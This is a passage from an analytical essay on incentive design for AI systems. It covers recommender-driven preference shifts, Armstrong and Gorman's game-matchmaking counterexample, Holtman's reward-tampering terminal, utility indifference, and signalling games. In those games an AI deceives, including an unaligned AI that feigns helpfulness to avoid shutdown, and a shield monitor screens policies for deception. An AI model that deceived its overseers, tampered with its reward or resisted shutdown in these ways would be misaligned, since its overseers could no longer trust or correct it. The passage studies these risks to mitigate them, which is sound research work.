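We can use the simulation's update rule to calculate which part of the drift depends on the incentive. Suppose a type of user starts with an interest of 0.6 in her favourite topic and about 0.27 in each of the other nine. Let $\theta$ be the angle between her list of interests and a pure interest in the favourite, so that her interest in the favourite is $\cos\theta$. Each time she sees the favourite, $\tan(\theta/2)$ is multiplied by about $e^{-0.003}$. It starts at 0.5, so after 500 showings it is $0.5\,e^{-1.5}\approx 0.11$, and her interest has risen to 0.98.

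The table compares this case with three others. In the last two rows, the user starts with two favourite topics at 0.6 each and equal interests in the other eight.

| User | Recommendations | Interest in a favourite at the start | After 500 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite | always the favourite | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| One favourite | random topics | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Two favourites | always the same one | 0.60 | 0.98 (the other falls to 0.17) |
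| Two favourites | both in turn | 0.60 | 0.69 each |

Removing the incentive slows the drift for the user with two favourites. A procedure that ranks networks by real clicks comes to rank the network that sticks to one topic above the one that alternates, because its users click 98 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the other. When the procedure uses the users' starting interests instead, both networks score 0.60, so the ranking no longer favours copying the network that narrows its users' tastes.

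Removing the incentive changes nothing for the user with one favourite, as with the panda posts when the first click had a probability of 0.55. The favourite gets the most clicks from her whether she has her current preferences, her initial ones, or those she would have after a period of random recommendations. Accuracy also hardly falls, because the best article for a user's initial preferences is usually still the best after those preferences change.

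The random recommender makes interests drift in the opposite direction. It raises all ten interests equally often, so after rescaling, a strong favourite loses ground to the rest. This drift is much smaller because the increases partly cancel out. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the result for context swapping to its effect on learning. Training on changing groups of users slows a network's learning at first, but it also prevents the network from fitting one group too closely, so its predictions eventually become more accurate. A more accurate network shows people their favourites more often, which makes interests drift faster in this environment.

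The random recommender helps us judge whether the remaining drift is manipulation. It changes its users' interests, but hardly anyone would say that it manipulates them, so drift alone cannot be the test. The accurate recommender is harder to judge. A newsagent who always puts a customer's favourite magazine on top of the pile may narrow her reading over the years, but most people would call that good service. They might be less sure if the magazine were extremist propaganda.

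The experiment's result is clearer on safety, since Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the environment is not stable. In their example, the content that a user finds most interesting, given her current view of the world, would also radicalise her. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise her would still show it to her.

### Penalising the change itself

If a recommender that serves its users accurately can do the same harm as one that manipulates them, designers could target the change in users directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift its users' preferences, and penalising shifts too far from those considered safe.

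They consider two sets of safe preferences: those a user starts with, and those she would develop with a recommender that picks content at random, which they call natural preference shifts. The training objective adds three scores with equal weight. Each measures how much engagement the user's chosen items would produce under one set of preferences. The first score uses her actual preferences at the time, the second her starting preferences, and the third the natural ones. A recommender that changes a user's preferences to match what it offers does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

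Carroll and colleagues test this on simulated users whose preferences they can observe. The users start with similar tastes. They would behave more predictably if their preferences moved to either of two other regions of preference space, so a recommender can gain engagement by moving them there. Short-sighted recommenders optimise only the current step, and far-sighted ones optimise the whole interaction.

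| Engagement measured by | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Short-sighted, penalised | Far-sighted, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender moves its users a long way towards one of the predictable regions. The short-sighted one does the same to a lesser degree, although it isn't rewarded for the later effects of shifting preferences. When scored by users' starting preferences, it closes only about a third of the gap between the far-sighted recommender and its penalised version. This agrees with the news site, where removing an incentive reduced the drift but left much of it in place. However, the comparison favours the penalised version, because Carroll and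 colleagues trained it to raise the same scores they used to compare the recommenders.

The penalty also reduces engagement by nearly 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is more than the slight loss they describe.

Nobody can observe preferences directly on a real site, so Carroll and colleagues also train a model to infer them from past recommendations and choices. They then train recommenders on users simulated by this model. When tested on the true users, the penalised recommender scores a total of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The model's estimates rank the two correctly but put the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice its true score. A designer relying on these estimates would pick the better recommender but underestimate the harm done by the worse one. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

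Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty gives the recommender an incentive to preserve users' preferences. Users pick items according to their actual preferences, and those picks score well under the safe preferences only if the two sets of preferences remain close, so the recommender gains by stopping users' preferences from drifting away. In a footnote, Krueger and colleagues distinguish having an incentive to preserve people's preferences from having no incentive to change them. They usually prefer the latter, because they don't want to prevent the changes that good arguments bring about.

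The incentive-based definition also covers gains from keeping an opinion unchanged, so it counts against the recommender that shifts its users least. That may be right, because a system that quietly steers a curious reader back to her old tastes is also interfering with her. But then we can't use the definition to judge which of these recommenders would leave users most like themselves.

### Which changes count as natural

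Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a recommender's users with people who could see all the available content and choose freely among it. Since no such people exist, they use random recommendations as an approximation, which can be far off. On the news site, a user who sees no recommendations keeps the same interests, while random recommendations gradually weaken her strongest interests. If we defined natural change by what happens under the random recommender, we would wrongly conclude that people naturally lose interest in their favourite topics.

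Starting preferences are not neutral either on a site that has been running for years, because earlier recommenders have shaped them. Carroll and colleagues suggest inferring what users liked before they joined, but this again depends on the learned model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, at each step and in total, relative to a reference policy. But it acknowledges that the right reference depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. For example, a change of taste that would be unusual in a middle-aged user may be ordinary in a teenager.

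A change can be good by someone's new preferences and bad by their old ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) includes this in its formal model, where the same event can have different values under the different preferences a person might hold. In the table above, the far-sighted recommender without a penalty ranks first by the preferences it produced and last by the initial ones.

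### How stable opinions are on real platforms

A path-specific objective needs no account of natural change if influence that nobody aims for does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable under such influence, because most people can think for themselves and are exposed to many competing influences. Several experiments support this suggestion.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on participants' attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and the news site's users also change very little over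 a handful of recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) finds that what people watch on YouTube itself mostly reflects their own preferences, though this finding is about viewing rather than belief.

Longer experiments find small effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned each person to the usual feed or to one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, posts likely to appeal to both parties or news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the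 other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had chosen most of the rankings in the hope of such an effect, but attitudes changed without any incentive in the algorithms themselves to change them. The change was small and in a direction that most people would welcome.

The strongest evidence against stability comes from X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 4,965 American users were randomly assigned to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other side did not measurably change. Switching from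 the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

This asymmetry affects how to interpret earlier studies that replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one and found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues show that X's algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and that people keep following them after the algorithm is switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore make people look stable when the algorithm has already changed them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) similarly argues that temporarily showing someone fewer posts from her own side does not undo the algorithm's past influence on whom she follows.

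Lasting effects can also arise when a platform is trying to do good. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign with a social purpose changed how users behaved. The recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The experiment measured engagement, so it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

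Users may be able to limit some of the drift themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a user who clicks on everything ends up with opinions biased towards the recommendations. In this model, she can keep the drift within a limit she chooses by clicking less as her opinions move, but she has to notice the drift and give up some content she would have enjoyed.

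None of these experiments compares a recommender that gains from changing beliefs with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. X's algorithm differs from a chronological feed in many ways, and the experiment cannot show whether the platform gained anything from its users' more conservative views. A direct test would give two groups recommenders that are identical except that one is trained with a path-specific objective, then measure both groups' beliefs months later.

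Even that test would only show how much of the influence came from the incentive. A path-specific objective cannot make people less susceptible to accidental influence, so its safety depends on what accurate recommendations do to the particular belief the designers want to protect. Farquhar and colleagues call stability contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. In the experiment on X, the same people's party allegiance held steady over seven weeks while their views on the war in Ukraine changed.

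## A game-matchmaking example where another variable carries the influence

On the simulated news site, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate what users with different interests would click on, because they had written the rule that turns interests into clicks. A company with real users has to learn such a rule from records of what people did. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that learning the rule this way can undo the remedy. Their counterexample is to the version of the frozen preference model that Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) presented in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*.

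### Two swords

A mobile game matches each new player with an opponent, and the matching algorithm is rewarded for what the player then spends on items. One profitable tactic, for which Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent, is to match a beginner with a more skilled player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, attributes the loss to the weapon, and buys it.

The match influences the beginner's spending by changing how she ranks the weapons. To remove the incentive, the designers train a model to predict spending, then score each match by what the player would have spent with her original ranking, "everything else being equal". Armstrong and Gorman ask what that phrase covers. A match also teaches the beginner something about how to play, so they add her skill to the diagram as a second variable that affects spending. The designers' score uses her original ranking but still uses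 her skill as changed by the match.

In the first case, the game sells a longsword and a much flashier sword that works equally well, and the beginner knows this at the start. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the flashy sword 20. After losing to a longsword, she still rates the swords equally and buys the longsword. After losing to the flashy sword, she overrates it and pays 20. Either way, she learns that swords are useful in play.

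Since skill is the same in every record, it cannot explain why some players pay 20 and others 5, so the model attributes the difference to the ranking. With the original ranking restored, both matches score 5, so the algorithm no longer gains by changing the player's mind. It also gains nothing by avoiding the flashy opponent. A small penalty has to break the tie, as the penalty for delay did for the barging agent.

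### A sword and a mace

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. It is still no better than the longsword, but players use it differently. A beginner who loses to a player with the mace overrates the weapon and also learns something about how to fight with it.

| Opponent's weapon | Ranking after the match | Skill after the match | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
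| Longsword | original | sword | 5 |
| Mace | mace overrated | mace | 20 |
| Mace, with the ranking put back | original | mace | never observed |

The remedy needs the last row, and no player has ever been in it. Let $r$ be 1 if the player overrates the mace and 0 otherwise, and let $k$ be 1 if she has learned to use a mace and 0 if she has learned the sword. Each of the following predictors fits all the records perfectly, whatever the weight $w$ on skill:

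$$\text{predicted spending} = 5 + 15\,\big[(1-w)\,r + w\,k\big].$$

In the records, $r$ and $k$ are always equal, so $w$ cancels out. The weight $w$ matters only when the designers set $r$ to 0 and leave $k$ unchanged. The longsword match then scores 5 and the mace match scores $5+15w$. If the model has put all the weight on ranking ($w=0$), the remedy works. If it has put all the weight on skill ($w=1$), the mace match scores 20, as it would without the remedy. For any $w$ in between, the algorithm still chooses the mace match, since even $w=0.01$ gives it a score of 5.15.

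An ordinary learning method is unlikely to reach $w=0$. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights gives equal weight to two inputs that always agree, so $w=0.5$ and the score is 12.5. If the engineers happen to record skill as 0 or 3 instead of 0 or 1, the same procedure gives $w=0.9$ and a score of 18.5.

More records of the same kind don't help. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that a predictor can fit everything an agent has observed and still be wrong about combinations it hasn't observed. He expects that preferring simpler predictors and adding some random exploration will solve this in most cases. But in this example the two extreme predictors are equally simple, and choosing opponents at random still produces only the first two rows of the table.

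### Correlated variables in general

The mutual information between two variables measures how much you learn about one by observing the other. It is zero when they are independent. If the game uses both matches equally often, ranking and skill have one bit of mutual information in the mace case, because each can be inferred exactly from the other, and zero bits in the sword case.

Armstrong and Gorman claim that mutual information between a protected variable and an unprotected one will generally undermine the remedy. If the model doesn't observe rankings, and some match raises spending by changing them, the skills typical of that match will be correlated with high spending, and the model will rely on those skills. Armstrong and Gorman allow that this correlation may weaken if the model does observe rankings and the original ranking is substituted. A carefully designed setup might cancel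 it completely, but they see no reason to expect that in general. A lender's model that may not use an applicant's race can use her postcode in much the same way.

The problem extends beyond the mace case because the agent's own action can also serve as the stand-in. Armstrong and Gorman's formal version of the remedy predicts spending from both the chosen match and the ranking. Even with two swords, nobody has ever met the flashy opponent and kept her original ranking, so a model could attribute the extra 15 to the opponent and recommend the flashy sword again. The remedy works in the sword case only because the diagram lets the match affect spending through ranking and skill alone. Holtman objects to that diagram in the discussion under the post. For example, an opponent who stole all the beginner's possessions would also raise her spending, because she would have to replace them.

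An action that reliably changes a variable is always correlated with it, so the designers need data on people whom the action happened not to change. The more effective the influence, the fewer of these people there are.

### When only a few players keep their ranking

Suppose that 10,000 beginners lose to the mace and ten of them keep their original ranking. The model can now estimate the missing row, but only from these ten unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because she likes the look of it. If one of the ten is such an artist and the other nine pay 5, average spending in the row is 6.5, which is more than 5, so the algorithm matches every beginner with the mace. Without the artist, the average is 5 and the advantage disappears. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that an agent trained this way becomes unpredictable,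 and may turn out surprisingly sensible or completely crazy.

In a follow-up post, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* (2021), Armstrong explains that the matchmaking example assumed an "evidential" counterfactual, or ordinary conditioning. The model in effect infers what people are like from the fact that they really did keep their ranking. Judea Pearl's causal counterfactual instead sets the ranking directly and cuts the causal arrows into it, so the ranking is no longer evidence about its causes.

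Armstrong thinks this only partly solves the problem, and uses a trial to explain why. A journalist giving evidence mentions that the accused took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. A juror who sets the brawl to "false" still has to explain why the journalist and the judge said what they did. The best remaining explanation might be a conspiracy to frame the accused. The juror would then conclude that he is innocent, which the judge surely didn't intend. Armstrong's preferred alternatives also change a few observations so that the imagined world stays ordinary, but they require a measure of how close two worlds are.

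For the game, Pearl's version is enough to make the question well defined. The definition of an instrumental control incentive holds each player's random noise fixed, so an ordinary beginner whose ranking is restored remains an ordinary beginner. The artist is a problem only when someone estimates the answer by averaging over people who kept their ranking. Her taste affects both her ranking and her spending, which violates the assumption that the noise in different variables is independent.

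### Side effect or manipulation by another route

In the discussion, one of the researchers behind the incentive framework accepted much of the criticism and agreed that side effects are especially likely when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. Carey and colleagues had called their concept a "control incentive". Everitt and colleagues renamed it "instrumental control incentive" in *Agent Incentives* to distinguish it more clearly from side effects.

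Armstrong replied that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because with mutual information the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The framework's author agreed that there might be subtleties, and the exchange ended there.

A thought experiment can separate the two readings. Suppose the game truthfully told the player after every match that the weapons are equally good, that she believed it, and that players who know this don't pay more for a mace just because they can use one. Mace matches would then bring in 5, and after retraining, the algorithm would have no incentive to arrange them. So it had been choosing the mace because the mace changes rankings, even though no ranking appears in its calculation. By contrast, the agent with the frozen preference model, which showed pandas when the first click had a probability of 0.55, would go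 on showing them even if they stopped changing the user's opinions, since she would click on them anyway. Its influence on her opinions is a side effect, while the matchmaker's influence is rerouted through another variable, and Armstrong's description fits the matchmaker better.

### Holtman's planning worlds and the cost of freezing more variables

Holtman has a general method for building agents of this kind. The agent learns about the real world, which he calls the learning world, and builds an edited model of it, the planning world. It finds the action that would be best in the planning world and performs it in the real one. The frozen preference model amounts to an edit in which opinions don't affect clicks.

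Holtman's main example is a terminal through which people can correct an agent's reward function. The agent can either make ten paperclips or type in a new reward function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ whatever happens. If its planning world is accurate, it types in the new function, and would do so even with a 1 per cent chance of success. Holtman edits the planning world so that the signal now on the terminal determines all later rewards. The agent then gains nothing by typing in a new function, so it makes paperclips.

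The edit covers only the terminal's signal. The terminal is made of metal, so the agent could still take it apart to make more paperclips. Holtman therefore distinguishes the direct incentive, which the edit eliminates, from indirect incentives along paths that remain. In the matchmaking discussion, he says he has settled on writing that such a method "suppresses the incentive" instead of "removes" it. For the terminal, he recommends also changing the surroundings, by putting it far from the factory and supplying scrap metal closer by. The corresponding change in the game would be to price the mace at 5. This would eliminate the advantage of $15w$ whatever the model had learned, but also the company's extra income.

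Holtman suggests freezing the player's skill as well as her ranking, so that both matches score 5 for every $w$. He adds that a designer who keeps finding and freezing more variables makes the agent steadily worse at raising purchases, and that picking opponents with a random number generator would be easier. *Counterfactual Planning* makes the same point in general terms. Deleting the reward would make an agent indifferent to everything, so the hard part is keeping it useful.

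With only two possible matches, freezing two variables is enough to reach that limit. If the algorithm breaks the tie by flipping a coin, half of all beginners still meet the mace, overrate it and pay 20. Half of the influence remains as a side effect, even though the incentive is gone. The algorithm also no longer has an incentive to choose opponents who would help a beginner learn to play well, so the remedy has removed some harmless influence too.

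A reader of the post suggested that the counterexample might no longer hold if some of the match's effect followed an arrow with no variable on it. Holtman replied that replacing a path through a variable with a single arrow, or the reverse, never has to change the diagram's predictions. The number of variables therefore depends on how much detail the designer wanted, and an arrow that looks direct may leave out any number of variables that could carry the influence.

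### Using chance to separate the variables

Armstrong's own preference is to build the counterfactual on a random event. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines people who keep explosives ready in case an AI turns against them, which gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator. He proposes making the explosion depend on a chance event such as a quantum measurement, and then changing the AI's utility function. For every possible history up to the event, the new function takes the worlds with an explosion, subtracts their average utility and adds the average utility of the worlds without one:

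$$v = u - U(\text{explosion}) + U(\text{no explosion}).$$

The AI now values the two outcomes equally on average, so it gains nothing by changing the odds. Because the event is random and in the future, nothing in the present carries information about it, and no correlated variable can take its place. However, Armstrong warns that if the AI discovers that the substituted outcome is impossible, the calculation may divide zero by zero. An estimate for the mace with the original ranking fails in the same way when no player has ever been in that row. The substituted outcome may also be possible but strange. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* considers an AI that is indifferent between people changing its goals and people trying to but failing by chance. If they failed, people would be trying again and panicking that something so improbable had happened.

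Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use random checks in a case much like the game. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to adults at the door and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. It starts giving everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. Staff check the age of 1 per cent of the people whose identification the robot hasn't asked to see. Armstrong and O'Rourke change the reward to count only drinks served to people whom staff have checked. The robot gains a point if the person is an adult and loses a point if the person is a minor. It can change who wears a wristband but not anyone's age, and it goes back to giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

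The game could also show players an honest comparison of the weapons after a randomly chosen 1 per cent of matches. Of 10,000 beginners who lost to the mace, about 100 would then have the mace skill and, if the comparison convinced them, their original ranking. They would be ordinary beginners rather than mostly artists, so their average spending would give the model its missing row.

### What is at fault

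The amount those 100 players spend would also show what went wrong. The table lists three possibilities. The true weight describes how players actually behave, and the learned weight is the one in the model.

| True weight on skill | Learned weight | Score of the mace match | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | nothing, apart from the tie |
| 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 | learning from limited data |
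| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | the choice of variables, if anything |

The error in the second row comes mainly from the learning, since a predictor that knew how players behave would give both matches 5. But the definition also has a problem. In the diagram under which this agent is optimal, no path runs through the ranking, so the definition implies that the agent isn't manipulating the ranking. It counts the agent as manipulating the ranking only if the diagram is enlarged to include the training records, where changed rankings did produce the high spending. The diagram for the preference model trained on old panda logs had to be enlarged in the same way.

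In the third row, the model has no errors. Players who have learned the mace pay more for it, even though they know it is no better, because it is the weapon they can use. The algorithm still picks the opponent who will teach a player the expensive weapon. Some people would call this manipulation, and others would compare it to a ski school that teaches on the brand of skis it sells.

The diagram does permit an incentive over skill here, and Armstrong and Gorman never dispute the graphical criterion. If knowing how to fight with a mace counts as a belief, the algorithm is manipulative under the incentive-based definition, and so is an algorithm that arranges good lessons because players who enjoy the game spend more. If skill doesn't count as a belief, neither algorithm is manipulative under that definition. Designers can protect whichever variables they like, but they need some other account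 of manipulation to decide which of a person's beliefs to protect.

In the framework of Farquhar and colleagues, designers could include skill along with ranking in the delicate state, but they would still have to decide what else belongs there. Stability offers little protection for whatever they leave out, because with any positive weight on skill, the matchmaker's training selects for the match that changes the player's mind.

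## Signalling games where removing deception also removes honest communication

In the matchmaking game, designers had to decide which of a player's beliefs to protect, and they couldn't use the incentive-based definition to choose. Deception is narrower than manipulation and suggests a simpler rule, since it concerns only false beliefs. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defines deception for learning agents and reports using the definition to reduce it. Ideally, a path-specific objective would stop an agent from lying and leave it free to inform people. Two small games show that an objective that stops the lying can also stop the agent from informing people.

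### Reading deception off behaviour

The definition uses structural causal games, which come from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A structural causal game is a causal influence diagram with more than one agent. Each decision node and utility node belongs to one agent, and each agent picks the policy that maximises its own utility. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own policy.

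Suppose that one agent, the signaller, acts first, and another, the target, sees the action and responds. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, the signaller deceives the target about a proposition if

- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision,
- the target believes the proposition, which is false, and
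- the signaller does not believe it.

Belief and intention both have behavioural tests. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that the other policy would be just as good if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* writes this as

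$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{Y_\pi}],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ the alternative, and $Y$ the set of intended outcomes. On the right, the agent follows the alternative but still gets the outcomes $Y$ that its own policy would have produced. To exclude side effects, no smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the inequality. The full version also limits the guarantee to the particular situations in which the agent needs it.

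The main technical result of Ward and colleagues is a set of graphical criteria for deception. Two requirements on the graph follow from the definition itself. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. Deception therefore requires a path

$$D^S \to \dots \to D^T \to \dots \to U^S$$

from the signaller's decision through the target's decision to the signaller's utility. The target must also be unable to observe whether the proposition is true. If it could, it would already be acting on the truth, so by the behavioural test it could not hold the false belief.

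### The war game

In the first game of Sahbane and colleagues, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. The target sees this action but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack. It also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

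An honest signaller does what it prefers. Against a target that attacks whoever retreats, it earns 3 when strong and 1 when weak, or 2.8 on average. A signaller that always defends earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, or 2.9 on average, so an ordinary agent learns to always defend. The target's best response to a defending signaller is to leave it alone, because nine out of ten signallers are strong.

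When the signaller is weak, this meets all three conditions. The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it holds back as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The signaller intentionally causes the target to hold back, because if the target were certain to do so anyway, honesty would earn the signaller 3.0 instead of 2.8, which is more than the 2.9 its current policy earns. The third condition holds even though the signaller acts the same whether it is strong or weak, and so has no belief about its own strength by the behavioural test, because the definition only requires that it not share the target's belief.

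Always defending is a mild kind of deception. It gives the target no information, and a target that received no signal would also hold back, because most signallers are strong. The signaller only fails to correct an assumption that an honest signaller would have corrected. Philosophers disagree about such cases. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), some count preventing a person from acquiring a true belief as deception.

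Sahbane and colleagues apply the path-specific objective by removing the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's. During training, the target's move comes from a distribution that the signaller cannot affect. Whatever that distribution is, honesty scores 0.1 more than always defending, because an honest signaller takes its preferred action every time. The trained agent is therefore honest. In the real game it earns 2.8, and the target now makes the right choice every time instead of nine times out of ten.

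*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a similar game with higher stakes. An AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences. It chooses whether to help, and a human who sees the choice decides whether to shut it down. The AI earns 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down. An aligned AI also earns 1 for helping and −1 for not helping, while an unaligned AI earns the reverse. In the equilibrium the paper analyses, the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down, so an unaligned AI earns 9. If training cut the path from the AI's choice to the human's decision, an unaligned AI would score better by not helping. The human would then shut it down, as a designer would want, leaving it with −9.

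### A signaller that would defend anyway

The following variant, which is not from Sahbane and colleagues, changes one payoff in the war game so that a weak signaller also prefers to defend. The table gives the signaller's expected reward, first against a target that attacks whoever retreats, and then with the target's move fixed at holding back.

| Policy | Original game | Original game, move fixed | Variant | Variant, move fixed |
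|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Defend only when strong | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

With the path cut, the trained signaller always defends. When the signaller is weak, the target misreads it exactly as before and loses the chance to attack. But the signaller doesn't intend this, since it would defend even if the target were certain not to attack. Under the definition, this isn't deception. In the terms used for recommenders, the target's false belief is side-effect influence.

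The result doesn't depend on the particular payoffs. Path-specific training chooses a policy by comparing rewards with the target's move fixed, and the test of intention uses the same comparison. Once the path through the target's move is removed, the agent cannot intend that move, so it cannot deceive anyone under the definition, even if it badly misleads them.

The case of an ordinary agent in the variant is less clear, because it has two reasons to defend and the verdict depends on whether the diagram gives them separate utility nodes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* allows for multiple reasons with the example of Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and intends all three. Suppose the diagram has one utility node for the preferred action and another for avoiding attack. If the signaller were guaranteed both the target's restraint and the reward for defending,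 retreating when weak would be just as good as defending, at 3.0. Guaranteeing only the restraint gives 2.9, and guaranteeing only the reward gives 2.8, so neither is enough alone. Under the full definition, the signaller therefore intends the target's restraint and is deceiving the target. If the diagram instead has a single node for total reward, guaranteeing that total is enough by itself, so the signaller no longer counts as intending the target's restraint.

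The definition in the 2022 paper by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli avoids this problem because it mentions neither belief nor intention. Roughly, a signaller has an incentive to deceive if three conditions hold: the target would have acted differently if the signaller had followed some worse policy, this influence would vanish if the target could see the truth for itself, and the target does not act as it would in that case. All three hold in the variant. Ward and colleagues meant their definition to cover side effects, and one of their examples is an AI that deceives a human while pursuing accurate predictions.

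The better verdict depends on the story attached to the payoffs. If a weak garrison stands its ground because it prefers to fight, few people would accuse it of deceiving the enemy. A doctor, by contrast, might sound confident whether or not she is sure, because hesitating embarrasses her. Her patients take unfounded advice as settled, but she would talk this way even if they were certain to follow her advice however she sounded. Some people would say she deceives her patients, and others that she is only careless with them.

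### A game in which the signaller can only inform

In the second game of Sahbane and colleagues, a number $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The signaller sees $X$ and reports a number. The target sees only the report and bets on the value of $X$. The signaller usually earns reward when the target bets correctly. But one time in ten, it would earn more if the target bet on the next number up (with 0 following 2), and it knows when this is the case.

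Sahbane and colleagues do not specify the payoff amounts. Suppose a correct bet always earns the signaller 1 and the profitable wrong bet earns it 2. If the target bets on whatever number the signaller reports, the results are as follows.

| Signaller's policy | Signaller's expected reward | Target's correct bets |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 1.0 | 100% |
| Lie when a wrong bet pays more | 1.1 | 90% |
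| Report at random | 0.4 | 33% |

An ordinary agent learns to lie one time in ten. Cutting the path stops the signaller's report from changing the target's bet, which is the signaller's only source of reward. Every policy therefore gets the same score, and the path-specific agent learns nothing. The target has no other source of information about $X$, so it loses too. A small penalty for false reports would break the tie in favour of honesty, but that honesty would come entirely from the penalty and not from the path-specific objective.

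The honest signaller has no reason to signal when its influence no longer counts, like the mathematics tutor who earns nothing for changing her students' beliefs. Sahbane and colleagues make the general point that an agent trained this way will not persuade, teach or coordinate with the human either. The honest signaller and the liar both intend the target's bet. They differ in the definition's second condition, the target's false belief, which the path-specific objective doesn't act on.

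Designers could instead remove a different arrow in this game by hiding from the signaller whether a wrong bet would give it more reward this time. Honest reports would then earn it 1.0 on average, whereas always reporting the next number up would earn 0.2, so it would learn to be honest. The target's bet would still be a means to the signaller's reward, so the signaller would still count as manipulative under an incentive-based definition that covers any belief, even though it never says anything false. This remedy also requires designers to know which observation gives the signaller its motive to lie, as they do in a game this small.

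### Checking each policy for deception

Sahbane and colleagues propose shielding as a more selective remedy. A shield is a monitor that replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, and here it examines whole policies during training. Training starts from a policy known to be safe. When the agent finds a better policy, the shield tests the three conditions for deception in every possible situation. If all three hold in any situation, the agent keeps its old policy. Otherwise, the new policy becomes the reference for later comparisons.

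| Training | War game | Reporting game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | deceptive, highest reward | deceptive, highest reward |
| Path-specific objective | honest, best honest reward | not deceptive, low reward |
| Shielding | honest, best honest reward | honest, best honest reward |

Shielding does better in the reporting game because it leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the target's bet and rejects only policies that do so by deception. Shielding is therefore only as good as the definition of deception it enforces. In the variant of the war game, the shield would approve the misleading policy if a single node held all of the signaller's reward. The shield also tests only the proposition that the designers supply, so a signaller that was honest about that proposition but deceptive about something else would pass.

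Sahbane and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept and acknowledge several simplifications. The games last one step, and their optimal policies can be worked out on paper. The reporting game has only six situations, so checking them all is easy, but a game with twenty yes-or-no facts would have more than a million. Sampling could reduce the work, though it might miss rare deceptions. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody has shown that it reliably finds a good policy.

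The target's policy is also fixed, which is reasonable only because the signaller rarely gains by lying in these games. If the signaller usually gained more from a wrong bet, the target would do better to bet one number below each report. A target that can learn would eventually do so, and the lie would stop working.

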